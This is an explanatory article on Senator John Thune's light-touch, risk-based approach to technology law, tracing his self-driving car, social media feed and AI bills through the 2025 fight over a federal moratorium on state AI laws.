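# John Thune's light-touch, risk-based approach to AI legislation

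## Who John Thune is and how he regulated technology before AI

John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, has served in the United States Senate since 2005 and as its Majority Leader since January 2025. He argues that the United States should regulate artificial intelligence lightly, through one national law, and should put legal duties only on the uses that could do the most harm. Before he introduced his first AI bill in 2023, he had spent eight years on other areas of technology law, including self-driving cars, social media feeds and data privacy. The bills he wrote in those years show fairly precisely what "light touch" means in practice.

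Thune's influence over technology law comes from the offices he has held. From January 2015 to January 2019 he chaired the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles bills on the internet, consumer protection and vehicle safety. A chairman chooses the subjects of hearings and decides which bills reach a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. Thune then gave up the chair to become majority whip, which the Washington Examiner's *Departing Congress leaves self-driving cars without direction* called the Senate's second-highest post. A whip counts votes in advance and presses colleagues to stay with the party. He was whip for six years, the last four in the minority, and stayed on the Commerce Committee.

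As Majority Leader, Thune decides which bills come to the Senate floor and when. He will lose that post in January 2027, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. He cannot pass much alone, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, and the quicker route, unanimous consent, fails if one senator objects. The unanimous consent requirement blocked the most ambitious technology bill of his chairmanship.

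### The argument from the internet

Thune explained his reasoning most plainly in *Rules of the Road for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a column he published about two weeks after introducing his first AI bill. He writes that internet companies grew explosively in the United States largely because the government did not impose heavy rules on a new technology, and that AI should get the same start. He also warns that if regulation stifles American AI early, China may pull ahead, with dangerous results for security and prosperity. He still wants Congress to protect consumers from "the riskiest applications of AI", and he presents the 2023 Thune-Klobuchar bill as a way to do so without heavy regulation. His examples of the wrong approach are President Biden's executive order on AI, which assigned work to several federal agencies, and the European Union's AI legislation.

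It is hard to test whether light regulation caused the success of American internet firms, because they also had early public research funding, a single market of some 300 million people and plentiful venture capital, and nobody can observe how they would have done under stricter laws in the 1990s. Thune needs only the weaker claim that light rules did not hold them back, which few people would dispute.

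The column combines two ideas. *Light-touch regulation* means that Congress imposes few, narrow duties and companies may build and release products without asking permission first. *Risk-based regulation* means stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm.

A government can adopt risk-based regulation without a light touch, or a light touch without regard to risk. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk, banning a few practices and imposing extensive duties on "high-risk" systems before they go on sale, and Thune still calls the European approach heavy-handed. In the US, Section 230, a provision of a 1996 statute, shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It is very light but takes almost no account of risk, protecting a recipe forum and a giant social network alike. Under both approaches, harmless products are left alone. The approaches conflict over dangerous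 products, because a risk-based rule imposes heavier duties and a light touch means keeping duties to a minimum. Thune faced this conflict over cars years before he faced it over AI models.

### First steps as chairman

Thune's first well-known intervention was a May 2016 letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company chose stories for its "Trending Topics" list. The technology site Gizmodo had reported claims by former contractors that Facebook's staff kept conservative stories off the list. Critics replied that a senator had no business questioning editorial choices that the First Amendment protects.

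The Commerce Committee held its first hearings on AI in the same period, though Thune did not chair them. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who later took over the full committee, chaired one in November 2016 as head of a subcommittee. Roger Wicker of Mississippi chaired another, on machine learning and automated decisions, in December 2017. Neither hearing led directly to a bill, but the issue of self-driving cars did, because existing law blocked a product that companies wanted to sell.

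### The AV START Act: self-driving cars

Thune introduced the AV START Act on 28 September 2017 with Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan. Thune's office argued in *Thune Introduces Bipartisan Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (2017) that automation could save many lives, because human error accounted for more than 90 percent of the roughly 35,000 road deaths in 2015. It was still unknown how often software would fail in place of human drivers, and much of the later dispute was about who should determine this before the cars went on sale.

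American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal motor vehicle safety standards, and they do not need a government licence for a new model. The Department of Transportation can test cars and order recalls afterwards. Many of the standards assume a human driver, so a car with no steering wheel or pedals cannot meet them. Its maker needs an exemption, which existing law limited to 2,500 vehicles a year.

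The text of the U.S. Senate's *AV START Act* (2017) dealt with this obstacle in two ways. A research centre inside the Department of Transportation would go through the standards and draft new wording wherever they referred to a human driver. If the Secretary of Transportation failed to finish a rule within a year of receiving that work, the centre's wording would take effect by default, so that delay in the department could not hold up the industry. In the meantime, manufacturers could apply for much larger exemptions. The committee cut the numbers before approving the bill:

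| Vehicles under one exemption | Existing law | Bill as introduced | Bill as the committee approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 2,500 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| Second 12 months | 2,500 | 75,000 | 40,000 |
| Each later 12 months | 2,500 | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Maker may ask for more | No | After 5 years | After 4 years |

Even the highest cap in the approved version was less than half a percent of the cars Americans bought each year. The Secretary had 180 days to decide on an application, and had to find that the cars were as safe as ordinary ones before renewing or enlarging an exemption. The committee also set the scheme to end after ten years, or earlier if a new federal standard made an exemption unnecessary. Thune's office described the caps as limits per manufacturer, but the text attached each cap to "the exemption", and some senators feared that a company could claim a separate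 cap for every model.

New standards did not exist yet, so the bill instead required a "safety evaluation report" from every maker of a highly automated vehicle, meaning a light vehicle that can do all the driving itself for at least part of a trip. The maker had to describe how it was handling nine subjects, including cybersecurity, crash protection, the recording of crash data, and the car's ability to detect pedestrians and cyclists. It had to file the report when it began testing and again at least 90 days before sale, then update it every year. A senior official had to certify that the report contained no untrue statement of a material fact. The committee's version added civil penalties for false reports and gave the department 60 days to publish each report it received, with trade secrets removed.

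The Secretary could review a report and demand more information, but could not make the sale or testing of a car conditional on that review. A company that filed a thin or worrying report could therefore start selling on schedule if the car met the existing standards or had an exemption from them. The department kept its older powers, including recalls. This is the clearest form of the light-touch approach, in which companies publicly assess themselves and the government intervenes after something has gone wrong.

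The third element was preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Under the committee's version, no state could regulate the design, construction or performance of a self-driving car on any of the nine subjects in the safety report. States kept their authority over traffic law, registration and licensing. Once a federal standard on a subject took effect, this special preemption ended and the ordinary rule applied, which requires a state's standard to match the federal one. But the bill set no deadline for federal standards. As introduced, it gave an advisory committee up to five years to recommend some and the Secretary another year to decide whether to act on them. In the meantime, states could not set their own standards, and the only document covering a subject would be the manufacturer's safety report on its own car.

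### Why senators blocked it

The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported that the committee approved the bill by voice vote on 4 October 2017, about a month after the House passed a similar one. Industry wanted the bill passed quickly. The Los Angeles Times article *Driverless-car makers want Congress to free them from state safety standards* (2018) reported that Uber and Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, had jointly written to urge its passage, warning of a "patchwork" of state rules. The argument for one national rule is stronger for driverless cars than for many other products, because a car cannot easily change its braking software when it crosses a state line.

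Five Democratic senators accepted much of that reasoning but still objected. In a letter of 14 March 2018 (Office of Senator Tom Udall, 2018), Udall, Dianne Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal, Kirsten Gillibrand and Edward Markey agreed that an interim framework had to come before detailed standards. Their main complaint was that the bill overrode state safety rules indefinitely, "even if federal safety standards are never developed". They wanted the override to expire, partly to give companies a reason to help regulators write the standards. They also wanted caps that applied to companies as a whole, privacy protection, and safety reports for partly automated cars already on the road. They asked for the reports because federal investigators were looking into a second crash in which a driver may have relied too much on such a system. Four days after the letter, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian,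 Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona.

By then, Feinstein, Blumenthal and Markey had placed holds on the bill, according to *Letter Outlines Concerns with AV Start Act* (Zimmermann, 2018). A hold is a senator's notice that he or she will refuse unanimous consent, and on a bill like this one it forces the leadership to spend days of floor time or give up. The bill's supporters thought the tactic irresponsible. *Debunking the Dilatory Objections to the AV START Act*, a reply to the five from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued that they were prolonging uncertainty for developers and the states.

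Thune and Peters compromised. The committee had already accepted 26 amendments, several of them from Blumenthal and Markey, and on 3 December 2018 its staff circulated a new draft with a list of concessions, the *Summary of Safety Improvements & Additional Edits* (2018). The Secretary would now have to begin writing standards on each subject the safety reports covered. Makers of partly automated cars would also have to file public reports, and companies that failed to file would face penalties. The draft also restricted clauses that send injury claims to private arbitration. The five senators had first asked for an expiry date on the override of state law, but the summary does not list one.

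The trial lawyers' association campaigned against the December draft as well, according to Supply Chain Dive, and the sponsors could not attach the bill to a spending measure before the session ended. "You can put a nail in that coffin," Thune said, as *Senate Bill to Regulate Self-Driving Cars Dead for Now* (Dodge, 2018) reported on 19 December. *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress* (Eno Center for Transportation, 2018) reported that a Toyota policy director called the failure "a missed opportunity", while the Consumer Federation of America said the bill would have put unproven cars on the road without critical oversight.

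The critics were more convincing on preemption. A single national rule is a reasonable goal, but for several years the AV START Act would have replaced state rules with manufacturers' reports instead of a national rule. Thune's position on exemptions was stronger, because they covered few cars and the government still had to find those cars safe. The episode also shows how he bargains, since he added reporting duties, penalties and rulemaking deadlines one after another but kept the override of state rules.

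### From privacy hearings to the Filter Bubble Transparency Act

While the car bill stalled, Thune turned to the large internet platforms. On 10 April 2018 he and Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Judiciary Committee, chaired a joint hearing at which senators questioned Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. That autumn Thune chaired two hearings on data privacy, the first with companies such as Google, Amazon and AT&T and the second with privacy advocates and a European regulator. California had just passed a privacy law, and the companies, which had long resisted federal rules, now wanted a federal law that would override it.

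After he became whip, Thune chaired the subcommittee on communications and the internet. In June 2019 he held a hearing there on "persuasive technology", meaning product design that keeps people on a site. Thune (2019) told the Senate that he had called the hearing partly to inform a bill he was already drafting. He introduced that bill, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, on 31 October 2019. Blumenthal, who had helped stop the AV START Act, co-sponsored it.

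A "filter bubble" is the narrowed view a person gets when a platform chooses what to show them based on what it has learned about them. Thune (2019) explained the idea in a newspaper column by imagining hardware stores that treat each customer differently. He argued that shoppers should be able to choose an ordinary store, or at least know which kind they are walking into. The bill turned this into two duties for platforms, telling users about the filter and offering them a version without it (Office of Senator John Thune, *Thune, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Internet Platform Transparency*, 2019).

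According to the law firm McGuireWoods, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Increase Internet Transparency and Consumer Control Over Content*, the bill called a ranking system an "opaque algorithm" if it ordered content using personal data that the user had not expressly supplied for that purpose, and an "input-transparent algorithm" if it used no such data. Search terms, saved preferences, current location and the accounts a person follows all counted as expressly supplied. Browsing history did not, and neither did inferences about the user, even those drawn from data the user had supplied. A feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first, would therefore be input-transparent, but moving cooking videos up because the user had lingered over one last week would make it opaque.

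The later House bill, the *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* (2021), would require a platform to show users a clear notice when they first encounter an opaque algorithm, though the notice need not be repeated. A prominent icon would let users switch between the two versions of the platform whenever the opaque one is running. Thune's office later called the second version "algorithm-free", which is an overstatement because a platform could still rank posts by their popularity among all users. The company would have to disclose that it uses an opaque algorithm, but not how the algorithm works. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, would enforce the law, and McGuireWoods noted that neither private citizens nor state attorneys general could sue under it.

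The bill's coverage depends on a company's size and not directly on its risk, so it could exempt a small platform with a dangerous design while requiring a large, harmless one to build the switch. Thune's office described its targets as platforms with more than a million users and over $50 million in annual revenue. The House text covers more companies, because it exempts a business only if it falls below both limits and has no more than 500 employees.

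Free-market critics object that even this goes too far. In *Ten Terrible Tech Bills from the 117th Congress*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute cited a Facebook experiment with a feed that lacked the usual ranking. People engaged much less, hid 50 percent more posts and saw more advertisements, because they scrolled longer to find what they wanted. The group concluded that users who dislike ranked feeds should change platforms, and that the bill would make the choice for them. The experiment is a good reason not to force unranked feeds on everyone, but a weaker argument against a switch that users can ignore. The group is right, though, that the bill goes beyond disclosure, since it would require companies to build and maintain a second product.

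Thune's other platform bill, the PACT Act, focused more on disclosure. He introduced it in June 2020 with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. It would have required platforms to publish their rules on user posts, answer complaints and report how much they removed. It would also have withdrawn Section 230's protection from large platforms that left up material a court had found illegal. Congress never passed it.

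### The recurring tools and the trouble with the precedent

Thune relied most consistently on disclosure in these years, from his questions to Zuckerberg in 2016 to the notices in the Filter Bubble bill. For products that could injure people, he added self-assessment by the company, as in the safety reports for cars. He was less consistent about a single national rule. He made it central to the AV START Act, but the House text of the Filter Bubble bill has no clause overriding state law. Throughout, he avoided new licences and any other requirement that officials approve a product before its release. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he was still urging a "light touch" on AI.

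Thune's platform bills also raise the best objection to his argument that AI should get the same light rules as the internet, because the companies that grew up under those rules are the ones he later accused of manipulating their users. In 2021, after the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked internal research on the harms of the company's products, he wrote in a CNN column that "this manipulation can have negative emotional effects" (quoted in S&P Global, 2021). His 2023 column held up the same period of internet policy as the model for AI and did not mention those harms.

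Thune could answer that Congress could not have foreseen personalised feeds in 1996, and that a narrow repair once the harm is visible may be less burdensome than broad rules written before anyone understands the problem. That answer depends on Congress enacting the repair. The 2019 bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's record of the *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* (2019). The Senate passed a later version in July 2024 as part of a children's safety bill, and the Office of Senator John Thune urged the House to take it up in *Thune Applauds Senate Passage of His Big Tech Transparency Bill* (2024), but that bill never became law. On 5 August 2026 the Commerce Committee unanimously approved the measure again as part of the Kids Online Safety Act, according to the Office of Senator John Thune in *Thune's Big Tech Algorithm Transparency Bill Unanimously Approved by Committee* (2026).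 Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, noted that the Senate would still have to settle its differences with a separate House bill. The measure was again awaiting a Senate floor vote nearly seven years after Thune first proposed it, even though he now controlled the Senate's calendar.

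## The 2023 Thune-Klobuchar bill and its two tiers of risk

Thune's first AI bill reused the central idea of the AV START Act, that companies should assess their own products and officials should not delay a release to review the results. His staff were showing colleagues a draft in July 2023, according to Axios' *Thune readies AI certification bill* (2023). At the time, some large technology companies and lawmakers favoured licensing, which would require a company to get official permission before releasing certain AI systems. Thune's spokesman told Axios that self-certification, in which a company declares that its own system meets a set standard, would cause fewer bottlenecks and leave more room for innovation.

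The draft became stricter in some ways and looser in others before Thune introduced it. FedScoop's *Top Republican working on 'light touch' AI bill* described a later version with heavier enforcement, including fines and bans on deploying a system. But the July draft would have required companies in both risk tiers to certify their systems, and by November the requirement covered only the upper tier.

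### Schumer's forums and the rival plans

Thune presented the bill as a counter to Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic Senate majority leader. In September 2023 Schumer opened the AI Insight Forums, closed-door meetings between technology leaders and senators. That month, in Politico's *Top GOP senator teams up with key Dem on ‘light-touch’ AI bill*, Thune called his bill "a good marker" against the "heavy-handed" approaches he suspected Schumer would suggest. Schumer's spokesperson replied that Schumer did not consider AI a partisan issue. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, the bill's lead Democrat, said Congress "just can't wait" to set rules for AI that affects matters such as credit ratings.

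Thune's main contribution to the Senate's AI work in 2023 and 2024 was legislation, and he was not one of the four senators who organised the forums. Klobuchar promoted the bill at a hearing on AI and economic growth, where Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute supported it with some reservations, according to the institute's *Sen. Klobuchar pushes risk-based AI rules at hearing on economic growth*.

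Schumer's plan was milder than Thune had predicted. In May 2024, Schumer and the other three organisers published a roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development and left the committees to write any rules. Thune's bill was therefore much more specific about companies' legal duties than the plan it was meant to counter.

The heavy regulation Thune feared came from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had co-sponsored Thune's Filter Bubble bill. R Street Institute's *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?* explained that their September 2023 framework proposed a new AI agency, licences for high-powered systems and wider liability for developers. Thune's bill would instead have let companies release their systems first and face penalties later. It would also have regulated systems according to their use rather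 than their power.

### Which systems the bill covered

Thune, Klobuchar and four colleagues introduced the bill on 15 November 2023. Two more senators joined later, for a total of four Republicans and four Democrats. The Commerce Committee amended the bill in July 2024 and published its version that December. Both texts appear in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), and they differ in which companies would have had duties.

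The lower tier, *high-impact AI systems*, originally meant systems "specifically developed with the intended purpose of making decisions" that significantly affect a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. The committee added government services. The upper tier, *critical-impact AI systems*, meant systems "used or intended to be used" for decisions in criminal justice, in directly running critical infrastructure, or in collecting biometric data (such as face scans) without consent. Neither tier included systems solely for the military or intelligence agencies.

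A system on either list also had to pose a "significant risk" to safety or constitutional rights. As introduced, the bill defined this as a "combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration risk", which on a plain reading requires all four at once and so excludes a rare but disastrous failure. The committee's definition required either severe harm or a high probability of substantial harm, which is much closer to how engineers think about risk.

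Neither version of the bill set a threshold for capability or computing power, so a general-purpose frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, would not have fallen into either tier because of its power alone. Duties began only when someone put a model to a listed use. Under the introduced text, an employer that screened applicants with a general chatbot could have argued that nobody had "specifically developed" it for hiring. The committee closed that gap by changing the phrase to "specifically deployed". The chatbot's developer would then have had to give the company deploying it information about the training data, the model's structure and its known risks. But a developer whose model could help someone design a biological weapon would not have had to report that danger to the government. The 2026 bill, by contrast, began with frontier models.

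### What companies would have had to do

The simplest duty concerned generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound. Large internet platforms would have had to tell users that content was AI-generated before they interacted with it. The introduced version applied to most public websites and apps, including search engines, and exempted only platforms run solely for non-profit research and companies that had few staff, low revenue and data on few people. The committee dropped both exemptions but limited the duty to platforms that mainly host users' own posts, so a search engine that displayed AI-written answers would no longer have needed a notice. The Commerce Department would have given a platform 15 days to correct a violation. It is unclear what would have happened if the platform failed to do so, because the bill's penalty clause names only companies that deploy high-impact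 or critical-impact systems.

A company deploying a high-impact system would have had to send the Commerce Department a transparency report before deployment and every year afterwards, and update it if the system's purpose or data materially changed. The bill as introduced required the report to cover the product itself, including its intended uses, the data it processed and the tests it had passed. The committee's version focused more on the company's procedures for finding, measuring and managing risks. Information about procedures is easier to standardise, but officials could learn less from it about whether a particular system works.

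For a critical-impact system, the company would have had to complete a risk assessment at least 30 days before release and repeat it at least every two years. It would then have had 90 days to send the Commerce Department a report, so officials might not have seen the first one until 60 days after release. They could have asked for more information, but the bill barred them from stopping a release because of what they read. Unlike the AV START Act, the bill did not require the department to publish the reports.

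Companies with critical-impact systems would also have had to meet government standards for testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Commerce, the department that contains NIST, would have written them in several steps:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, it would appoint an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities and consumer groups.
2. Within a year, it would produce a three-year plan, including a process for deciding whether particular standards were necessary at all.
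3. It would send the plan to Congress and the advisory committee, and could then propose standards for public comment.
4. Each standard would normally take effect between six months and a year after Commerce issued it.

The bill set no deadline for the first standard, and companies would have had nothing to certify until one existed. Each company would then have certified its own system, but could not issue a certificate that it would have known, with reasonable care, to be false or misleading. The committee removed the word "self" from the heading of the certification provision but left the procedure in place. Commerce could grant temporary exemptions for systems at least as safe as the standard required.

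For each violation, Commerce could have imposed a fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The committee based the second figure on the value of the deployed product. If a company broke the law intentionally, Commerce could have banned it from deploying critical-impact systems, and the committee extended that power to high-impact ones. The committee also gave Commerce explicit authority to investigate, including after a complaint from an outsider. The introduced text had provided for action "upon learning" of a violation but gave officials no clear way to learn of one.

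### A hiring tool and a power grid

Suppose a software company runs a tool that rejects the lowest-ranked job applicants for hundreds of employers, and an electricity company installs a system that reroutes power when a line fails. The committee's version would have treated them as follows:

| | Hiring tool (high-impact) | Grid system (critical-impact) |
|---|---|---|
| First filing | Transparency report before deployment | Report within 90 days of a risk assessment, which the company must finish 30 days before deployment |
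| Later filings | Every year, and after a material change | New assessment at least every two years |
| Certification | None | Self-certification once a standard applies |
| If the company does not comply | Commerce orders the report and may impose a fine after 15 days | Commerce may impose a fine if the company does not correct the problem |
| If the system fails a standard | No standard applies | Company tells Commerce, fixes the system and reports within 10 days of that notice |

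The bill as introduced left it unclear who would have to file a report on the hiring tool, because it exempted "end users" without defining them. Under the committee's definition, the software company would file, and employers that used the tool unmodified would not have to. An employer that retrained it on its own staff records would become a deployer and have to report too. Neither version required the tool to meet any standard of accuracy or fairness, although ordinary discrimination law would still have applied.

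The committee's definition also created a drafting problem, because it covers a hiring system only if the system "poses a significant risk to safety or violates rights" under the Constitution or federal law. Few hiring tools endanger anyone's safety, so on a literal reading the software company would have to file a report only if its tool was already breaking the law, and filing would look like admitting that. In *US senators introduce bill to establish AI governance framework* (2023), the law firm DLA Piper had expected the high-impact tier to have the larger effect because it contained far more systems. That was reasonable for the bill as introduced, but the committee's wording could have left the tier nearly empty.

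The committee's changes improved the bill's handling of the grid system. The introduced text tied the first assessment to the date a company made its system "publicly available", which a utility might never do with control-room software. The committee added the word "deployed". It also increased the potential fines for expensive equipment, so that a violation involving a $10 million system could have cost the utility $20 million.

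### NIST's research and advice to agencies

The bill also gave NIST work that put no direct duty on companies. NIST would have researched *content provenance*, meaning records of a piece of media's origin and alterations. This research would have covered watermarks, which are signals embedded in a file, and software that detects AI-generated media. NIST would have tested the methods at no more than two federal agencies and reported to Congress within a year. Another provision would have had NIST research ways to detect "anomalous behavior" in AI systems, which was the closest the bill came to addressing the risks of frontier models themselves.

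NIST would also have advised federal agencies on overseeing high-impact systems in their own fields. As introduced, the bill gave each agency 90 days to accept the advice or refuse it with reasons. The committee removed the right to refuse and required 14 departments, including Labor and Education, to each write an oversight plan that followed NIST's guidelines within two years. This little-discussed part of the bill was potentially the most burdensome, because the guidelines would have covered how to establish regulations.

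### A national approach without preemption

On 28 November 2023 Thune made the case for the bill on the Senate floor. In the prepared text published by Sen. John Thune's office (2023), he praised the light regulation of the internet and called for a "bipartisan, nationwide approach in Congress". He criticized President Biden's executive order on AI as too broad and too easy for a later president to reverse. Donald Trump did revoke it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

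The speech does not mention state laws, and neither version of the bill contains a clause overriding them. Federal law would have displaced a state rule only under ordinary constitutional principles, for instance where a company could not obey both. A state could therefore have required independent bias tests for the hiring tool on top of the federal report. The R Street Institute noticed the omission at once and pointed out that some industry groups were already asking for preemption. Leaving it out may have helped Thune recruit Democratic sponsors, since preemption had been the main Democratic complaint about the AV START Act. His first AI bill would have created a national rule and left the states free to add their own, a weaker position on preemption than he had taken on self-driving cars.

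### Supporters and critics

The bill drew support from groups that seldom agree about AI. The conservative Heritage Foundation praised it as "narrowly targeted". IBM, which sells AI systems to businesses and had a stake in the outcome, told Politico that the bill was a moderate balance between doing nothing and licensing. The Center for AI Policy, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, also endorsed it in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024).

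R Street made the most detailed case for the bill. It argued that the bill built on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary practices developed with companies and outside experts, so it would give firms familiar methods and avoid creating a new agency. R Street also thought a moderate bill was more likely to pass than the Hawley-Blumenthal plan. It worried most that Commerce might read the law broadly and become a licensing agency in practice. The ban on blocking a release because of a risk report offered some protection, but officials could still have written demanding standards.

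An analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, quoted by R Street, objected that the bill was "jumping the gun" by setting standards before anyone understood what different industries needed. Thune said in his floor speech that the bill would not rush the country into regulation. That was a fair answer, since Commerce had to consider whether each standard was necessary and could impose none until it had published a plan. The reporting burden was a stronger objection. The small-company exemption applied only to the generative AI notices, so under the introduced version a small lender could have had to file the same annual report as a large bank. The committee reduced the burden by letting several deployers file jointly and by accepting compliance with another federal agency's risk rules.

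Critics of self-certification feared that companies would be too easy on themselves. Fortune (2024) reported this worry among labour unions and academics about similar state bills, which relied on companies to report discrimination in their own systems. Thune told Politico that his bill had safeguards besides self-certification. Carmakers also self-certify, but they do so against existing standards, and the government can test their cars. Thune's bill had no standards at the start, and the introduced version gave Commerce no explicit power to investigate. The committee's version was more credible on investigation, but it still did not require independent or random checks.

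The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called the bill the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress, but it wanted two changes. Maximum fines would rise with a company's gross receipts, and a clause that let companies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information would be narrowed so they could not use it to avoid the bill's requirements. Both changes would have strengthened the bill without requiring companies to get a licence. A $300,000 fine means little to a company with billions in revenue, and a company that leaves everything confidential out of a report may not be able to explain in it why a system is safe.

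### Committee approval and expiry

The Commerce Committee approved the amended bill by voice vote on 31 July 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). It approved nine other AI bills that day, including the TEST AI Act, which Thune co-sponsored and which would have improved NIST's facilities for testing AI systems. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican and soon to be its chairman, complained that several of the bills on the agenda moved the country towards European-style regulation, as DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) reported. He said he would oppose the AI bills on the floor, apparently including Thune's, unless their sponsors amended them, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024).

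In *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), published by his office, Thune asked Schumer to hold a floor vote "as soon as possible". *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), by the law firm Mintz, rated the chances of passage in an election year as very slim, though Schumer had spoken of openings in September and December. Schumer, who controlled the calendar, never scheduled a vote. But with Cruz opposed, unanimous consent was unlikely, so a vote would probably have used scarce floor time. The committee did not file its amended text until 18 December. The bill expired with that Congress on 3 January 2025, the day Thune succeeded Schumer as majority leader.

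## State AI laws and the Take It Down Act in 2025

In 2025, Thune's first year as majority leader, the Senate quickly passed with his support a law against sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Republicans also tried twice to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, and failed both times. Thune publicly defended the first attempt in June but gave it up when it lacked the votes to pass.

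### The Take It Down Act

Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar wrote the Take It Down Act to deal with intimate images, real or AI-generated, published without the consent of the person shown. Thune was a co-sponsor when the Senate first passed the bill in December 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Unanimously Passes Cruz-Klobuchar Bill Stopping AI ‘Revenge Porn’*, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended.

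The final text of the U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the victim did not willingly expose, in a public or commercial setting, what the image shows. If the victim is a minor, they need only show that the publisher intended to humiliate, harass or abuse the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum prison term is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. An AI-made image counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, so the law does not cover an obvious cartoon.

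Platforms that mainly host users' posts must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. The criminal ban applied immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare. The National Law Review (2026) reported that their duties took effect on 19 May 2026.

The Senate spent almost no time on the Take It Down Act. On 13 February 2025, Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, asked for unanimous consent to take the bill out of committee and pass it, and nobody objected, according to the Congressional Record (2025). The majority leader's office normally clears such requests with both parties beforehand. The House then passed the bill by 409 votes to 2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*, and Trump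 signed it on 19 May.

Critics argue that people will use the law's removal process against lawful images and that whoever posted an image has no way to challenge its removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The law makes wrongful removals more likely because it protects a platform that wrongly removes something in good faith and penalises one that wrongly leaves it up. In December 2024 one senator warned in the Congressional Record (2024) that the rule could push encrypted messaging services to weaken their security, but let the bill pass.

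The 48-hour deadline is a heavy requirement by Thune's usual standards and much stricter than the annual reports in his own AI bill. He accepted it for a harm that had already happened to identifiable people, and the law punishes an act without regulating a technology. It doesn't require anyone to test a model or report on it, and it places no duties on a company that only makes an image generator.

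The bill's easy passage is weaker evidence of how Thune would treat a rule that companies opposed, because Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all backed it. The bill also avoided the fight over state law because its criminal section leaves other laws in force. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, 31 states already had laws explicitly covering sexual deepfakes. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Bill to Protect Teenagers from Online Image Abuse* (2025) described the bill as a national minimum.

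In *Senate Republicans Keeping Our Foot on the Gas*, a floor speech of 3 June, Thune (2025) listed the Take It Down Act among his majority's achievements. He also praised a resolution blocking California's electric vehicle mandate, which he said would raise prices across the country. He was willing to overrule a state if he thought its rules affected other states. By then the House had sent the Senate a much broader proposal to override state laws.

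### The moratorium in the budget bill

The House's 2025 budget bill included a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) cites Colorado's broad AI Act, several California laws and a Utah consumer protection law as examples of what states had passed.

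Supporters chose the budget bill because Congress can pass it through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of 60 votes. Under that procedure, however, senators can strike out provisions that have little to do with federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws could have been removed on those grounds. Cruz, by then chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. States that wanted certain broadband grants would have to leave AI unregulated for ten years. After a further small change, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, allowed the provision.

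On 25 June 2025 Thune defended the moratorium in an interview for Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*. He said the United States would lead in AI by avoiding "a heavy hand of government". He expected "some version" of the moratorium to survive but said members' objections might change it. When the interviewer asked how Congress could know which policies would work ten years later, Thune replied, "I don't think you can." He said Congress could set some basic parameters but would have to "tweak" them later. The interviewer also asked whether the moratorium would restrict the states for a decade, and Thune said everybody was trying to answer that question.

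These are good reasons for writing rules that Congress can revise, but the moratorium contained no rules for AI companies. Congress could have lifted it early or passed a national law to fill the gap, and Thune said he hoped to legislate "at some point". According to National Review's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Must Balance Ethics and Innovation*, he pointed to his earlier bill with Klobuchar as an example of safeguards he could support. But Mike Rounds, South Dakota's other Republican senator, told Axios that passing anything in Congress in a reasonable time had become extremely difficult. Rounds also wanted a consistent national policy in the long run.

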